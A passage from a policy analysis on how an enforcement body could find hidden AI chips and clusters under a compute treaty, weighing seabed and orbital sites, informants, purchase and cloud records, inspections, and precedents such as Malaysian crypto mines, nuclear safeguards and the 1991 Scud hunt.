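In a calm lake, 150 MW of heat would warm the water by about 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C in summer, when only the top layer mixes, and that might be detectable. On most open coasts, the current spreads the heat until the rise is smaller than natural variations of 0.3 to 0.5°C. The Landsat-8 satellite has thermal pixels 100 meters wide and can't see through clouds. Satellites have followed warm water from a Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but the plant had a capacity of about 5,900 MW and released the water at the surface.

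Sound works a little better. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply (100 or 120 hertz), and Teague and colleagues estimate that a microphone could pick up the cluster at about 5 to 20 km. Their simple formula gives 3 to 60 km, but they narrow the range because sound fades faster in shallow water than the formula assumes. Covering 1,000 km of coast would take about 100 permanent microphones if each could detect sound from 5 km away in either direction, or 25 if each could detect it from 20 km. Territorial waters extend 22 km from shore, so most of these microphones would require the coastal state's permission.

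The harder problem is identifying the source of a sound that the microphone picks up. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms hum at the same frequencies as the cluster, and a single offshore wind turbine may be louder than the entire cluster, at about 156 decibels compared with 127 to 147. Small underwater drones could show whether the source is a cluster by taking sonar images of the seabed. The cluster would cover only 2 to 9 hectares, so a drone could survey it quickly once a microphone or a tip had provided a location. An agreement would have to explicitly grant the right to carry out these surveys.

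#### Shipyards and cable ships

Construction is much easier to detect. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 shipyards could make the pressure-resistant hulls. Of the roughly 60 cable-laying ships in the world, perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables that the cluster needs. These ships broadcast their position by transponder. Radar satellites can detect ships at night and through clouds, so analysts can compare the two sources to look for any ship that has stopped broadcasting.

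Cable ships are probably a better target than submarine yards. Teague and colleagues also describe capsules filled with fluid at the same pressure as the surrounding sea, which in principle need less strength than a submarine hull. They focus their sound estimates on this type because reviewers doubted that anyone would use the gas-filled type for frontier training. If the reviewers are right, the list of submarine yards may leave out some possible builders, but either type would need a large power cable.

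Watching the ships would miss any cable laid before the agreement took effect, and a new cable might look like part of a wind farm. Stored ship-tracking data and old satellite images could reveal some of the earlier cables. For new ones, the enforcement body could require advance notice of every large power cable and check what it connects to. Repairs could also reveal a site, since a cluster that breaks down as often as Meta's would need ships to keep returning to the same place.

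Teague and colleagues conclude that a violator would more likely choose an underground site or a building that looks like ordinary industry than the seabed. Workers can reach the chips there, and deliveries attract little attention. Such a site may be easier to detect in operation than one on the seabed, but building it is much less conspicuous. Their conclusion seems right for a large training run. They don't assess a single capsule running a finished model. It would need far fewer repairs, but it would still need a cable and a vessel to install it.

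This is a reason for an enforcement body not to spend much on ocean-wide searches. Tracking a few dozen ships and shipyards should cost far less than listening along every coast, and it would cover the stage when a large underwater project is most exposed.

### Orbit

Elon Musk has promoted data centers in space, which would face the same limits on communication as Panthalassa's vessels. A satellite in low orbit moves far more than any truck or ship, circling the Earth about every 90 minutes, but it is among the easiest platforms to follow. Radar and telescopes track it, and analysts can usually predict its path days ahead.

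A satellite's size limits how many AI chips it could run, though its orbit doesn't reveal whether it carries any. Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter. Solar panels that convert 30% of this into electricity would need roughly 250 square meters to supply 100 kW, and the satellite would also need large radiators to get rid of the heat. An outside observer could estimate the satellite's power from the size of its panels and radiators. To count the chips, inspectors would have to see the satellite before launch, with the consent of the country launching it.

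## Finding dispersed networks through people, purchases and inspections

A node just under the MIRI draft's registration limit draws about 16 kilowatts, so an enforcement body can't reliably tell it from a shop or a small workshop using satellites or power records. But somebody has to buy its chips, rent its room, pay its bills and replace its broken parts, and a violator with hundreds of nodes has to do this hundreds of times. The enforcement body can instead look for the organization that runs the nodes.

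### People who could report

A small team in a single secure building can run one cluster. A dispersed network needs people to install and maintain equipment at every location, and Rahman counts each of them as a potential informant. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, also include contractors and local residents who notice something suspicious. Informants can also report on chips that companies sold years ago, most of which cannot report their own location.

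Counting every worker probably overstates the number of useful informants. Under the MIRI draft, anyone may own a single node of 16 H100-equivalents, so a technician who looks after one node sees nothing illegal. Only people who know about several nodes, such as purchasing staff, network engineers and accountants, could recognize a violation. A reporting program should aim its publicity at them.

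Wasil and colleagues list what a whistleblower program needs: anonymous channels, money, legal support, job protection, and cooperation between countries so that people can report across borders. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch for misusing customers' money shared $83 million, a fifth of the $415 million settlement.

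Money doesn't help someone who can't reach the enforcement body. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined violator might physically or digitally stop staff from making contact, and suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the value of interviews depends on how well accomplices can lie, and governments could abuse any technology for detecting lies. Inspectors also have to know whom to interview, and could start with engineers at declared AI companies, who may know of colleagues who left for jobs they wouldn't discuss.

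### How exposure grows with the number of nodes

Suppose each node has a 1% chance per year of someone reporting it, independently of the other nodes. The chance that nobody reports any of n nodes in a year is 0.99^n, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^n. The table applies this formula to three of Rahman's networks, at 1% and at a lower rate. Both rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real one.

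| Nodes | Single-cluster equivalent (FLOP) | One year at 0.1% per node | One year at 1% per node | 740 days at 1% per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^24 | 0.2% | 2% | 4% |
| 34 | 10^25 | 3% | 29% | 50% |
| 625 | 3.8×10^25 | 46% | over 99% | over 99% |

Dispersal therefore protects small projects but makes large ones easier to detect. The two-node project exceeds the MIRI draft's ceiling, yet it has a 96% chance of finishing its run without a report. The enforcement body would need a yearly reporting rate of about 16% per node to have a 50% chance of receiving a report before the run ends, and that rate seems unachievable.

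Hurrying wouldn't help the violator much. A six-month run needs at least four times as many nodes as a two-year one, each for a quarter of the time, so total node-years and the chance of a report both stay the same or rise. The violator also has to carry out at least four times as many installations, and installation is probably when the most outsiders see the equipment.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the nodes' risks of exposure are independent. One manager may hire everyone, and one crew may look after many nodes. A loyal crew makes all of its nodes safer, but a single member who talks may expose them all at once.

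This matters most for a state that controls its staff. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the state's control works perfectly and nobody ever reports anything. In the remaining 10% of cases, control fails and each node has a 10% yearly chance of a report. The average rate per node is still 1%, but the chance of at least one report in a year is about 10% for both 34 and 625 nodes, compared with 29% and over 99% before. Once the network has a few dozen nodes, adding more hardly raises the risk, because it depends mostly on whether the state's control holds.

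MIRI's April blog post claims that a violator could never rule out a technician reporting the network. That is true, but a violator may accept that risk. The post also assumes tens of thousands of nodes, while Rahman's largest network has 4,706 nodes and the one that reaches 10^25 FLOP has 34. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious, calling the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

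### Rewards for reporting smuggled chips

According to National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*, American informants can already report export violations to a Justice Department pilot program, and private citizens can sue on the government's behalf over matters such as customs fraud.

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would create a Commerce Department program for reporting export control violations. Anyone could submit a report, including people who aren't American citizens. They could do so anonymously, though the department could ask for a name before paying a reward. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if so, open an investigation. If the information led to a fine, the informant would receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Compliance staff and internal auditors would usually get nothing for what they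 learned in those jobs, unless, for example, they had told their company first and waited 120 days.

Export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. Illegally exporting $1.6 million in hardware, the cost of Rahman's two-node network, could therefore bring a fine of $3.2 million and a reward of $320,000 to $960,000. That might tempt an employee of even a very small project to report it.

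The Senate passed the bill without objection on May 20, 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own version 43 to 1 in April, according to *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. In June, Representative Kean's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding the measure to a larger bill, apparently the annual defense legislation. But it isn't one of the three chip bills that Eastland reported in December as cleared for the final defense package. It still appears to need approval from the full House, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January.

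Even if it passes, the act will cover only export violations. Someone who reports an illegal training run on chips that never left the United States would get no reward, which is why Rahman proposes a parallel program for unauthorized training. Paying informants out of fines also fails when the violator is a foreign government, because no one will collect a fine from it. The enforcement body would then have to offer informants fixed sums and probably a safe place to live.

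### Purchases and payments

Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, and that investigators compare these reports with customs data. If a region imported far more AI chips than its declared sites needed, investigators could start searching there. Banks already report suspicious activity to the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. In the early 2010s, one such report led investigators to an international bribery scheme, resulting in several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million.

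The smuggling record suggests that Rahman is too optimistic in considering purchases of hundreds of millions of dollars easy to detect when private companies make them in market economies. In the Supermicro case described earlier, prosecutors allege that a front company bought $2.5 billion of hardware. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a news report from May, quotes a senator's office as saying that investigators and journalists have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of over $100 million each. People eventually noticed these purchases, but often only after the chips had gone.

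Knowing the buyer may not be enough either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Megaspeed, the Singapore company with the unexplained gap in its chip count, as a major Nvidia customer. Nvidia knew who the buyer was, but an investigator needs delivery addresses and resale records as well as invoices to follow the chips.

Small purchases are even harder to single out. Rahman's 625-node network costs $441 million, but each node costs only about $700,000, an ordinary order for a university or an engineering firm. Each node has 16 H100-equivalents, and the world stock of 20.2 million used in the earlier balance would make up about 1.3 million lots of that size. Checking every lot would mostly mean bothering honest owners, so investigators have to group purchases by the people behind them and add up each group.

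Investigators could begin with chips that have dropped out of the registry and work outward from the last known buyers. A group of companies would be worth inspecting if they share a director, a bank account or a maintenance contractor and together own more chips than their declared premises hold. This works only where companies must disclose their real owners and banks answer requests from abroad. It also reveals little about chips that changed hands before anyone kept such records, and a government that buys for itself can keep its accounts secret.

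### Cloud records and network traffic

A violator can also rent chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) treats the companies that rent out compute as intermediaries in AI regulation. These companies know who pays them and how much computing each customer uses, so they can report customers who pass a threshold. A customer could try to avoid being reported by splitting one large job into several that look unrelated.

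Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring. Banks have long dealt with customers who similarly split a large cash payment so that no part reaches the reporting limit. Seferis and Fist derive a detection method from what a cloud company could realistically observe, and analyze how it would perform against a range of adversaries. They conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical", although future changes in how developers use compute could stop the method from working.

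Large jobs are hard to split among accounts unnoticed. An H100 running at 40% of its theoretical speed needs about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations, which costs $14 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Split among 100 accounts, that is $140,000 each, and the rental company should notice 100 customers of that size with similar jobs in its records. A job of 10^24 operations split the same way would cost $14,000 per account, which looks like normal business.

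Each cloud company sees only its own customers, so a regulator would need to combine records from several of them under common rules for checking identity. Cloud records also don't cover violators who own their chips, as in all of Rahman's networks. Checking these records can still close off renting, the easiest alternative to buying hardware, which forces violators to leave traces in purchase records instead.

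American authorities have limited power over the renting itself. The November export rule described earlier relies on licenses for shipping or using the chips. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote use of some chips. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House has passed the act.

Rahman judges that trying to find nodes through their internet traffic appears to favor the violator, even though the nodes have to exchange updates for months.

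### Rahman's ratings

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well each would work if governments implemented it and how much it would burden innocent people.

| Countermeasure | Against non-states | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
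| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These ratings are judgments, unsupported by any experiment or track record. Rahman doesn't rate financial investigation, although he recommends it. The ratings also don't account for the size of the network. A "high" rating for whistleblowers may be right for a company with 625 nodes but hardly for a group with two.

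None of the six measures rates above medium against a state, yet MIRI's blog post concludes that a violator would be "highly unlikely" to keep such a network secret. The ratings and the conclusion could both be right if several medium measures add up to a strong one, as Rahman also believes. But a state that can keep its staff quiet can probably also hide its purchases and delay inspectors, so the measures may all fail together.

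### From a lead to a confirmed site

A tip or a suspicious purchase gives the enforcement body an address at best. Before sending anyone, it can compare the address with the registry, the electricity account and the lease, which costs little and rules out many false leads. It has to do this quickly if the chips could move. The Senate bill's 60-day limit for judging a report might be acceptable when the chips are in a building, but an Armada container can be running at a new location in six days.

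Inspectors who enter a site would first count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the registry. They would then work out whether the site exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in speed or memory. If it does and is unregistered, it is in violation. If it doesn't, the owner can say that the node is a private machine, and Rahman doubts that a regulator could always disprove this.

If the node holds a complete copy of the model, the copy may help show that the node was part of a larger network. A node of 16 H100-equivalents can do less than a twelfth of 10^25 FLOP in 740 days, so if inspectors found that the model had received 10^25 FLOP of training, other chips must have taken part. The owner might claim to have downloaded the model, so inspectors would compare it with published ones. This assumes that inspectors can read the files and estimate the training compute, and the estimate might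 be rough.

After finding one node, investigators would look for the others by tracing the addresses it exchanges data with, the people and bank accounts behind it, and other chips from the same purchase. MIRI's post says only that such evidence "may" connect one node to the rest, and nobody has tested how often it would.

Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected nodes at the same time, because newer training methods can continue when some nodes drop out. If inspectors closed 10 of 34 nodes, the other 24 would need at most about 40% longer to finish the training run. The first inspection would also warn the operators of the remaining nodes. Where every node holds the full model, missing even one would preserve all the training done so far.

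Waiting to coordinate visits also gives the violator more time. A month of preparation is only 4% of a two-year training run, so the delay is usually worth it. But the 34-node network passes the MIRI draft's ceiling after about 74 days, and a violator who is already running a dangerous model could do harm at any time. In such cases the enforcement body should probably close the nodes it knows about and accept that it will lose some of the others. Staffing also limits coordination, since visiting 625 nodes simultaneously with four inspectors per site would take 2,500 inspectors, which only national police forces could supply.

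### Warrants and private homes

In the United States, inspectors normally need a warrant from a judge to enter private premises without the owner's consent. Closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers and mines, can be exceptions. Congress could try to put licensed owners of AI chips in the same category, which would make it easier to inspect known sites. But a violator with a hidden node has no license, so investigators would still need enough evidence to persuade a judge. A flag from the satellite search in the earlier example, where only one flag in 556 is right, would be far too weak.

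Police may need a warrant even to observe a home from outside. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents suspected a man in Oregon of growing marijuana under heat lamps and pointed a thermal camera at his house from the street. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was a search. Police need a warrant if they use technology that isn't in general public use to learn details about the inside of a home that they otherwise could have learned only by entering.

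The *Kyllo* ruling protects homes. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the same court had allowed the government to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant, so taking images of warehouses and industrial estates is legally much safer. A thermal survey of a whole city would be riskier because it would include houses. The *Kyllo* test also depends on whether the public generally uses the technology, and thermal cameras have become much cheaper since 2001, so a court might decide differently today.

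The ruling may hinder the search for AI chips less than one would expect. A node of 16 H100-equivalents in a house would use about 13 times as much electricity as the average American home, and the utility would have a record of it. In Kyllo's case, the agents applied for their warrant with informants' tips and his electricity bills as well as the thermal image. Tips and electricity records could support a warrant for a hidden node without any thermal image. They would be less convincing for a node in a workshop, where 16 kilowatts is unremarkable.

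Kyllo doesn't limit what a foreign intelligence service can photograph from orbit, but the service has no right to enter the building without a treaty.

### Inspections under a treaty

Rahman presents challenge inspections as an established practice. Citing Wasil and colleagues, he writes that the United States and Russia conducted them on each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. These inspections are a loose precedent because they checked declarations at bases the two countries had declared to each other under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. In an AI agreement, they would correspond to visits to known sites. Eighteen was also the most that each side could carry out in a year, and the inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

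Two other treaty systems come closer to a search for undeclared sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team enters its territory. It may then take up to 108 hours to let the team into the site, which makes about five days in all. While the team waits, it can monitor vehicles leaving the site. No member has used this right since the convention took effect in 1997.

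The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can ask for a special inspection when a country's explanations don't satisfy it. It has used this power twice for undeclared sites. Romania invited the agency in 1992, after a change of government, and North Korea refused its request in 1993.

The record gives little reason to expect governments to use challenge inspections freely against hidden chips. A country that demands one publicly accuses another, may reveal how it got its information, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. It also invites a demand in return. The right to demand inspections may still deter violations, but a count of zero inspections doesn't show whether it does.

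National law can weaken the right further. The American statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. A country with advanced AI would have reason to want the same exception, since inspectors could see valuable models and code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests limiting what inspectors learn to what they need, and notes that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate itself a violation. A refusal would then have consequences even if nobody saw the chips.

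New START may be more useful as a model for the number of inspections than for their targets. An AI agreement could give each side a fixed number of visits per year to undeclared places of its choice, without having to present evidence. The agreement proposed in MIRI's post would allow random inspections as well as those based on suspicion. If visits happened every few weeks, each one would be less of an accusation, and inspectors could follow a real lead without revealing that they had one.

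## What comparable searches cost and found

No government has yet searched a whole country for hidden AI chips, so nobody knows from experience what this would cost or how many sites it would find. But utilities, inspectors and air forces have searched for other hidden equipment. Illegal cryptocurrency mines are the closest physical match. Searches for secret nuclear plants show how a search goes when the violator is a state, and the 1991 hunt for Iraqi missile launchers shows how it goes when the target can move.

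### Illegal cryptocurrency mines

A cryptocurrency mine is a room full of specialized chips that run calculations day and night to earn digital money for their owner. Like a small AI site, it draws power steadily and gives off heat. Electricity is its main running cost, and in Malaysia many miners steal it.

Khoo and Yunus reported in *RM5bil lost to power theft* that Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional, found 14,489 premises using stolen power between 2020 and late 2025. The utility lost RM5.14 billion (about $1.2 billion), mostly to cryptocurrency miners. That is about RM355,000 per site, which at an assumed price of RM0.50 per kilowatt-hour would pay for a load of about 80 kW for a year, or 40 kW for two years. The average mine was therefore probably smaller than a container with 100 H100-equivalents.

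Power records should be of little use for finding sites of that size, because many ordinary businesses have similar loads. The Malaysian utility did better because it was looking for theft. It checks meters for tampering, watches for jumps in demand, and is trying out meters at local transformers. A transformer meter measures all the electricity a group of customers uses. If the customers' own meters add up to much less, somebody in the group is stealing. A hidden AI site that paid for all its electricity would leave no such gap, so the Malaysian results probably overstate how well a utility could find AI chips.

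Officials also use methods that don't depend on electricity theft. They use drones to look for unusual heat, and officers carry handheld power sensors, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Malaysia cracks down on illegal Bitcoin miners after $1B in stolen electricity* (Ngo, 2025). Some investigations start when neighbors complain about strange birdsong, which turns out to be a recording played to cover the noise of the machines. The utility has also built an internal database of suspects, according to *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (The Block, 2025). DW reported that police stepped up raids in 2025 with energy regulators and anti-corruption officers.

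The utility doesn't seem to be running out of mines to find. The energy ministry had counted 13,827 premises by August 2025, according to *TNB loses RM4.6b to crypto theft*. If the two counts are comparable, the utility found about 660 more in the next three months, or about 220 a month, slightly more than the average of about 200 since 2020. In May 2026 a deputy minister still put the losses at RM700 million a year, according to Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining Power Theft Costs Nation RM700 Mln A Year* (2026), compared with an average of about RM870 million since 2020. More than five years of searching may therefore have cut the losses by about a fifth, though changes in the price of bitcoin could also explain the difference. Officials now find mines in homes as well as in business premises.

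Finding a mine often didn't lead to the people behind it. The utility's 14,489 finds led to only 77 formal investigations, though one investigation may cover many premises. In 85 cases, the person whose name was linked to the site was a victim of identity misuse. Investigators looking for AI chips would have the same trouble with electricity accounts and leases, and it would matter more because they need to trace the rest of the network from one node.

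China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021 and could order utilities and local officials to enforce the ban. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had close to half of the world's mining in April of that year. Its estimate fell to zero in the summer but was back to about a fifth by January 2022. The Cambridge researchers thought many miners had carried on covertly. On these estimates, even a powerful state acting on its own territory removed only about half of the activity in the first months. Iran's state electricity company has offered cash to people who report unlicensed mines, but it is unclear how many mines were found this way.

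Mining also produces value sooner than AI training does. A miner earns money from the first day, so a mine can pay for itself even if the police close it after a year. A training run produces most of its value at the end, so a raid halfway through could waste most of what the violator has spent. Running a finished model is more like mining, because each copy is useful immediately and works without the others. Malaysia's experience of closing sites while new ones keep opening is therefore a better guide to searching for sites that run finished models than for training runs.

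### Secret nuclear plants

Before 1991, the IAEA mainly checked the nuclear material and facilities that countries declared to it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study for the US Congress, the IAEA assumed that national intelligence services would discover any secret plants. Its inspectors typically couldn't enter a building next door to one they visited regularly. Iraq built prototype facilities for making bomb material at the same locations as its inspected civilian ones, and the inspectors missed them.

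After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to visit suspected sites as well. In the month or so before they arrived, Iraq removed much of the most incriminating equipment, including machines for enriching uranium, and made up explanations for the rest. The inspectors wiped dust from surfaces and sent it to laboratories, which can identify particles a thousandth of a millimeter across. The results helped disprove Iraq's explanations. The IAEA says it had mapped and neutralized the whole program by the time inspections stopped in 1998.

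Outsiders also provided the first leads in the best-known later cases. An exiled Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. American, British and French intelligence services already knew about a second Iranian plant, built into a mountain at Fordow, when Iran admitted to it in 2009. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and IAEA inspectors reached the site only the following year, when they found uranium particles.

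Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds the same pattern in the IAEA's wider work. The agency identifies suspect sites mainly through voluntary tips from national intelligence services, which Baker considers irreplaceable. It spent about $150 million on verification in 2022 but has no comprehensive process of its own for finding undeclared plants. According to Wasil and colleagues, it routinely uses satellite images to check what governments have told it and to plan inspections. Baker also says that the strongest version of the system, which gives inspectors wider access, has had no known major failures. This is encouraging, but a secret plant that nobody has found would not be a known failure.

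#### The search that the IAEA costed and never adopted

The IAEA has considered searching whole regions without waiting for a tip. Under wide-area environmental sampling, it would collect air, water, soil or vegetation at many points and look for traces of secret nuclear work. A 1997 agreement provides for this, but only after the agency's Board of Governors approves its use. A 1999 technical study examined facilities that could make 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards* (Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski) reports that the study found air samples offered the best chance of detection per sample, but that the cost "could be high". The study's participants also wanted field trials first, because the results depended heavily on their assumptions.

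Dillon (2006), in *Wide Area Environmental Sampling in Iran*, worked out what such a network might cost. Garry Dillon had led the IAEA's team in Iraq. He placed air-sampling stations on a square grid, with extra ones along the border:

stations = area ÷ (R²/2) + length of border ÷ (R/√2)

R is the distance at which a station could still detect a plant. Iran covers 1.65 million square kilometers and has 5,400 km of land border, so it needs about 400 stations if R is 100 km and 33,764 if R is 10 km. Dillon calls the larger number unmanageable and priced only the 400-station network. The other two rows of the table show the larger network and a version that covers only the most promising tenth of the country, both priced at his cost per station.

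| Detection range | Stations | Samples per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 400 | 10,400 | $16.7 million |
| 10 km | 33,764 | about 880,000 | about $1.4 billion |
| 10 km, a tenth of the country | about 3,400 | about 88,000 | about $140 million |

The IAEA's entire inspection department had a budget of about $121 million in 2004, so even the third version would have cost more than all the department's other work. Dillon warns against assuming that the cheapest network would detect anything. More than 60% of that network's cost is laboratory analysis. It would require 10,400 samples a year, about five times as many as the agency collected in the first five years of ordinary swipe sampling, and more than the world's most sensitive laboratories could then process. Adding plant and water samples would push the cost toward $30 million.

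The same $16.7 million would have paid for about 300 ordinary inspections at about $55,000 each. Dillon calculates the latter figure in his slides, *WAES & All That* (2006), by dividing the department's budget by its 2,199 inspections in 2004. He concludes that unfocused sampling across a country is "poor value for money", but that sampling guided by good intelligence is extremely hard to defeat.

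*Screening of Potential Sites for Undeclared Nuclear Facilities*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, also refers to the "exorbitant costs" of monitoring such large areas. *A Concept for the Affordable and Rapid Deployment of a WAES Capability* (2024) notes that experts have assessed wide-area environmental sampling (WAES) many times and mostly found it very costly. It proposes driving a truck-mounted laboratory to selected places. At the time, the IAEA's Board had not yet approved the use of WAES.

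Blanket monitoring can be affordable, though, when sensors can detect the target from far away. A worldwide network of 300 stations detects nuclear explosions by picking up the waves they send out and by sampling the air, and Baker puts its budget at about $100 million in 2020. Dust from an enrichment plant thins out quickly with distance, so sensors have to be close. The heat and noise of an AI site also fade quickly, so a network of ground sensors for finding AI chips would probably have costs like Dillon's. Satellites avoid this problem because one camera covers a large area, but they produce the long lists of false alarms described earlier.

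#### Dust stays, chips don't

A plant that has handled certain kinds of uranium can stay contaminated with its dust for years, so inspectors who arrive late can still prove what happened there. AI chips leave no comparable trace. If a violator had a month's warning and removed the chips, inspectors would find a room with a large power connection and a lot of cooling, which might be suspicious but wouldn't prove much. An agreement on AI would therefore need faster inspections than the nuclear agreement did, or better records of where each chip has been.

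Iraq hid its work beside inspected buildings because inspectors had the right to enter only those buildings. Anyone monitoring a known AI site should therefore have access to neighboring buildings too, especially if they share its power supply. This would cost little, since inspectors would already be there. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly found that taking samples at declared nuclear sites had a modest cost, while monitoring the air over wide areas would be very expensive.

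A target can also become less visible as its technology improves. Older enrichment methods wasted so much energy that a satellite might have detected the heat. Centrifuges, which replaced them, use much less energy, though they place unusual loads on the power system. Each generation of AI chips similarly does more computing per megawatt.

### Missile launchers in Iraq

In January and February 1991, Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, mostly from trucks. The US-led coalition flew 2,493 sorties (flights by single aircraft) against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, an official US study quoted in Frontline's *weapons*, counts about 1,500 strikes on targets connected to Iraq's missiles. Pilots reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed another 20 or so.

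The survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one launcher. Most or all of the objects they hit were decoys, or vehicles such as tanker trucks that looked like launchers to infrared and radar sensors. UN inspectors later found no hard evidence that aircraft had destroyed any either, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. Pilots' reports during the war had suggested that Iraq was rapidly running out of launchers.

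The searchers had one big advantage, since a launcher reveals its position when it fires. American satellites detected the heat of each rocket, and strike aircraft crews saw the launch themselves on 42 occasions, but they located the target well enough to attack it only 8 times. More than 80% of launches took place at night. A launcher could be 8 km away within ten minutes, so the aircraft had to search a circle of about 200 square kilometers, and after twenty minutes the circle would be four times as large. According to SOF News' *Desert Storm*, launcher crews also moved frequently at night and drove to a different hiding place after firing.

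Commandos on the ground reported more success. One team found nine mobile launchers under a highway bridge, and another discovered preparations for a final volley of up to 29 missiles. But these were wartime reports, and the survey questions the commandos' claims as much as it does the pilots'.

AI chips on a truck are easier to catch in one way, because containers take days to set up and a good lead therefore stays useful for longer. This doesn't hold if the container is already on the road, since after ten hours at 60 km/h it could be anywhere within 600 km. The chips are also harder to catch in another way, because training produces no flash. The nearest equivalent may be when somebody uses the finished model and others notice the effects, but by then the training is over.

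Any search could make mistakes like these false kills. Infrared sensors could not tell a launcher from a tanker truck, and a satellite can't always tell a data center from a refrigerated warehouse. The enforcement body should count a site as found only when an inspector has seen the chips. If it counts false finds, the chip balance will show fewer missing chips than there really are, and the search might end too early.

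### Tips against blind search

The three cases mostly favor following leads over searching everywhere.

| Target | What gave it away | What limited the search | Nearest equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines in Malaysia | Tampered meters, unusual demand, neighbors | New mines kept opening | Gaps in the chip registry, neighbors |
| Secret nuclear plants | Intelligence and exiles, then samples taken on site | Inspectors lacked access | Informants, then serial numbers and files on site |
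| Iraqi launchers | The launch itself | Aircraft arrived too late | Perhaps the effects of a finished model |

Malaysia is a partial exception. Its utility found thousands of small sites by monitoring customers systematically rather than waiting for tips. But it already had the meters and customer records, and electricity theft creates a mismatch that honest use doesn't. For AI chips, the equivalent is matching serial numbers, as described earlier. An enforcement body that wants to search systematically should probably do that before the national satellite survey.

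Leads are useful only if searchers can act on them. In the Iraqi desert, the coalition had leads accurate to within a few kilometers but still lost most of the launchers because its aircraft couldn't react fast enough. The IAEA faces a legal obstacle. Baker explains that intelligence tips play a vital role only in countries that have accepted the agency's wider inspection rights, because elsewhere it has no authority to follow them up. So money spent on informants may be wasted if the enforcement body can't get into the building quickly.

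It also matters who follows up the tip. Intelligence services keep their methods secret and are loyal to one country, so other governments may not believe them. Baker suggests that this is why an IAEA investigation is useful even when a national service already knows about a plant. A dispute over hidden AI chips would probably similarly need national services to supply the lead and a more neutral body to confirm it.

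This evidence is biased because it covers only the plants and mines that somebody found. Tips may look effective partly because the cases without a tip are still secret. A violator with loyal staff and no talkative neighbors could be missing from all three records. As a compromise, Dillon suggests ranking areas by how well their power, water, roads and geology could support a secret plant, and closely monitoring the most suitable tenth or less. An enforcement body could do the same for AI compute, ranking areas by spare grid capacity and fast network connections.

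### Disruption without discovery

The hunt for launchers may have reduced missile fire even if it destroyed none of them. Iraq fired about five missiles a day in the first ten days of the war and slightly more than one a day in the remaining 33. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine argued that the hunt should be judged by whether it had slowed or discouraged the launches.

At five a day, Iraq would have fired 215 missiles in 43 days. The most reliable count, according to Frontline, is 86. If the hunt accounts for the whole difference, it prevented one launch for every 19 sorties. It probably accounts for less, because Iraq may have planned to fire most heavily at the start or held missiles back for later, and the coalition also bombed factories and storage sites. But Iraq had launched missiles faster in 1988, during its war with Iran, when it faced no comparable hunt.

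The benefits were also partly political. According to a US Department of Defense paper, leaders in Washington worried about the diplomatic consequences of the Scud attacks, while most senior air commanders did not consider the missile a very credible military threat. The hunt used "considerable resources" that the commanders would probably have spent on other targets. An enforcement body could face the same pressure after a widely reported scare about hidden chips, and might then search mainly to be seen acting.

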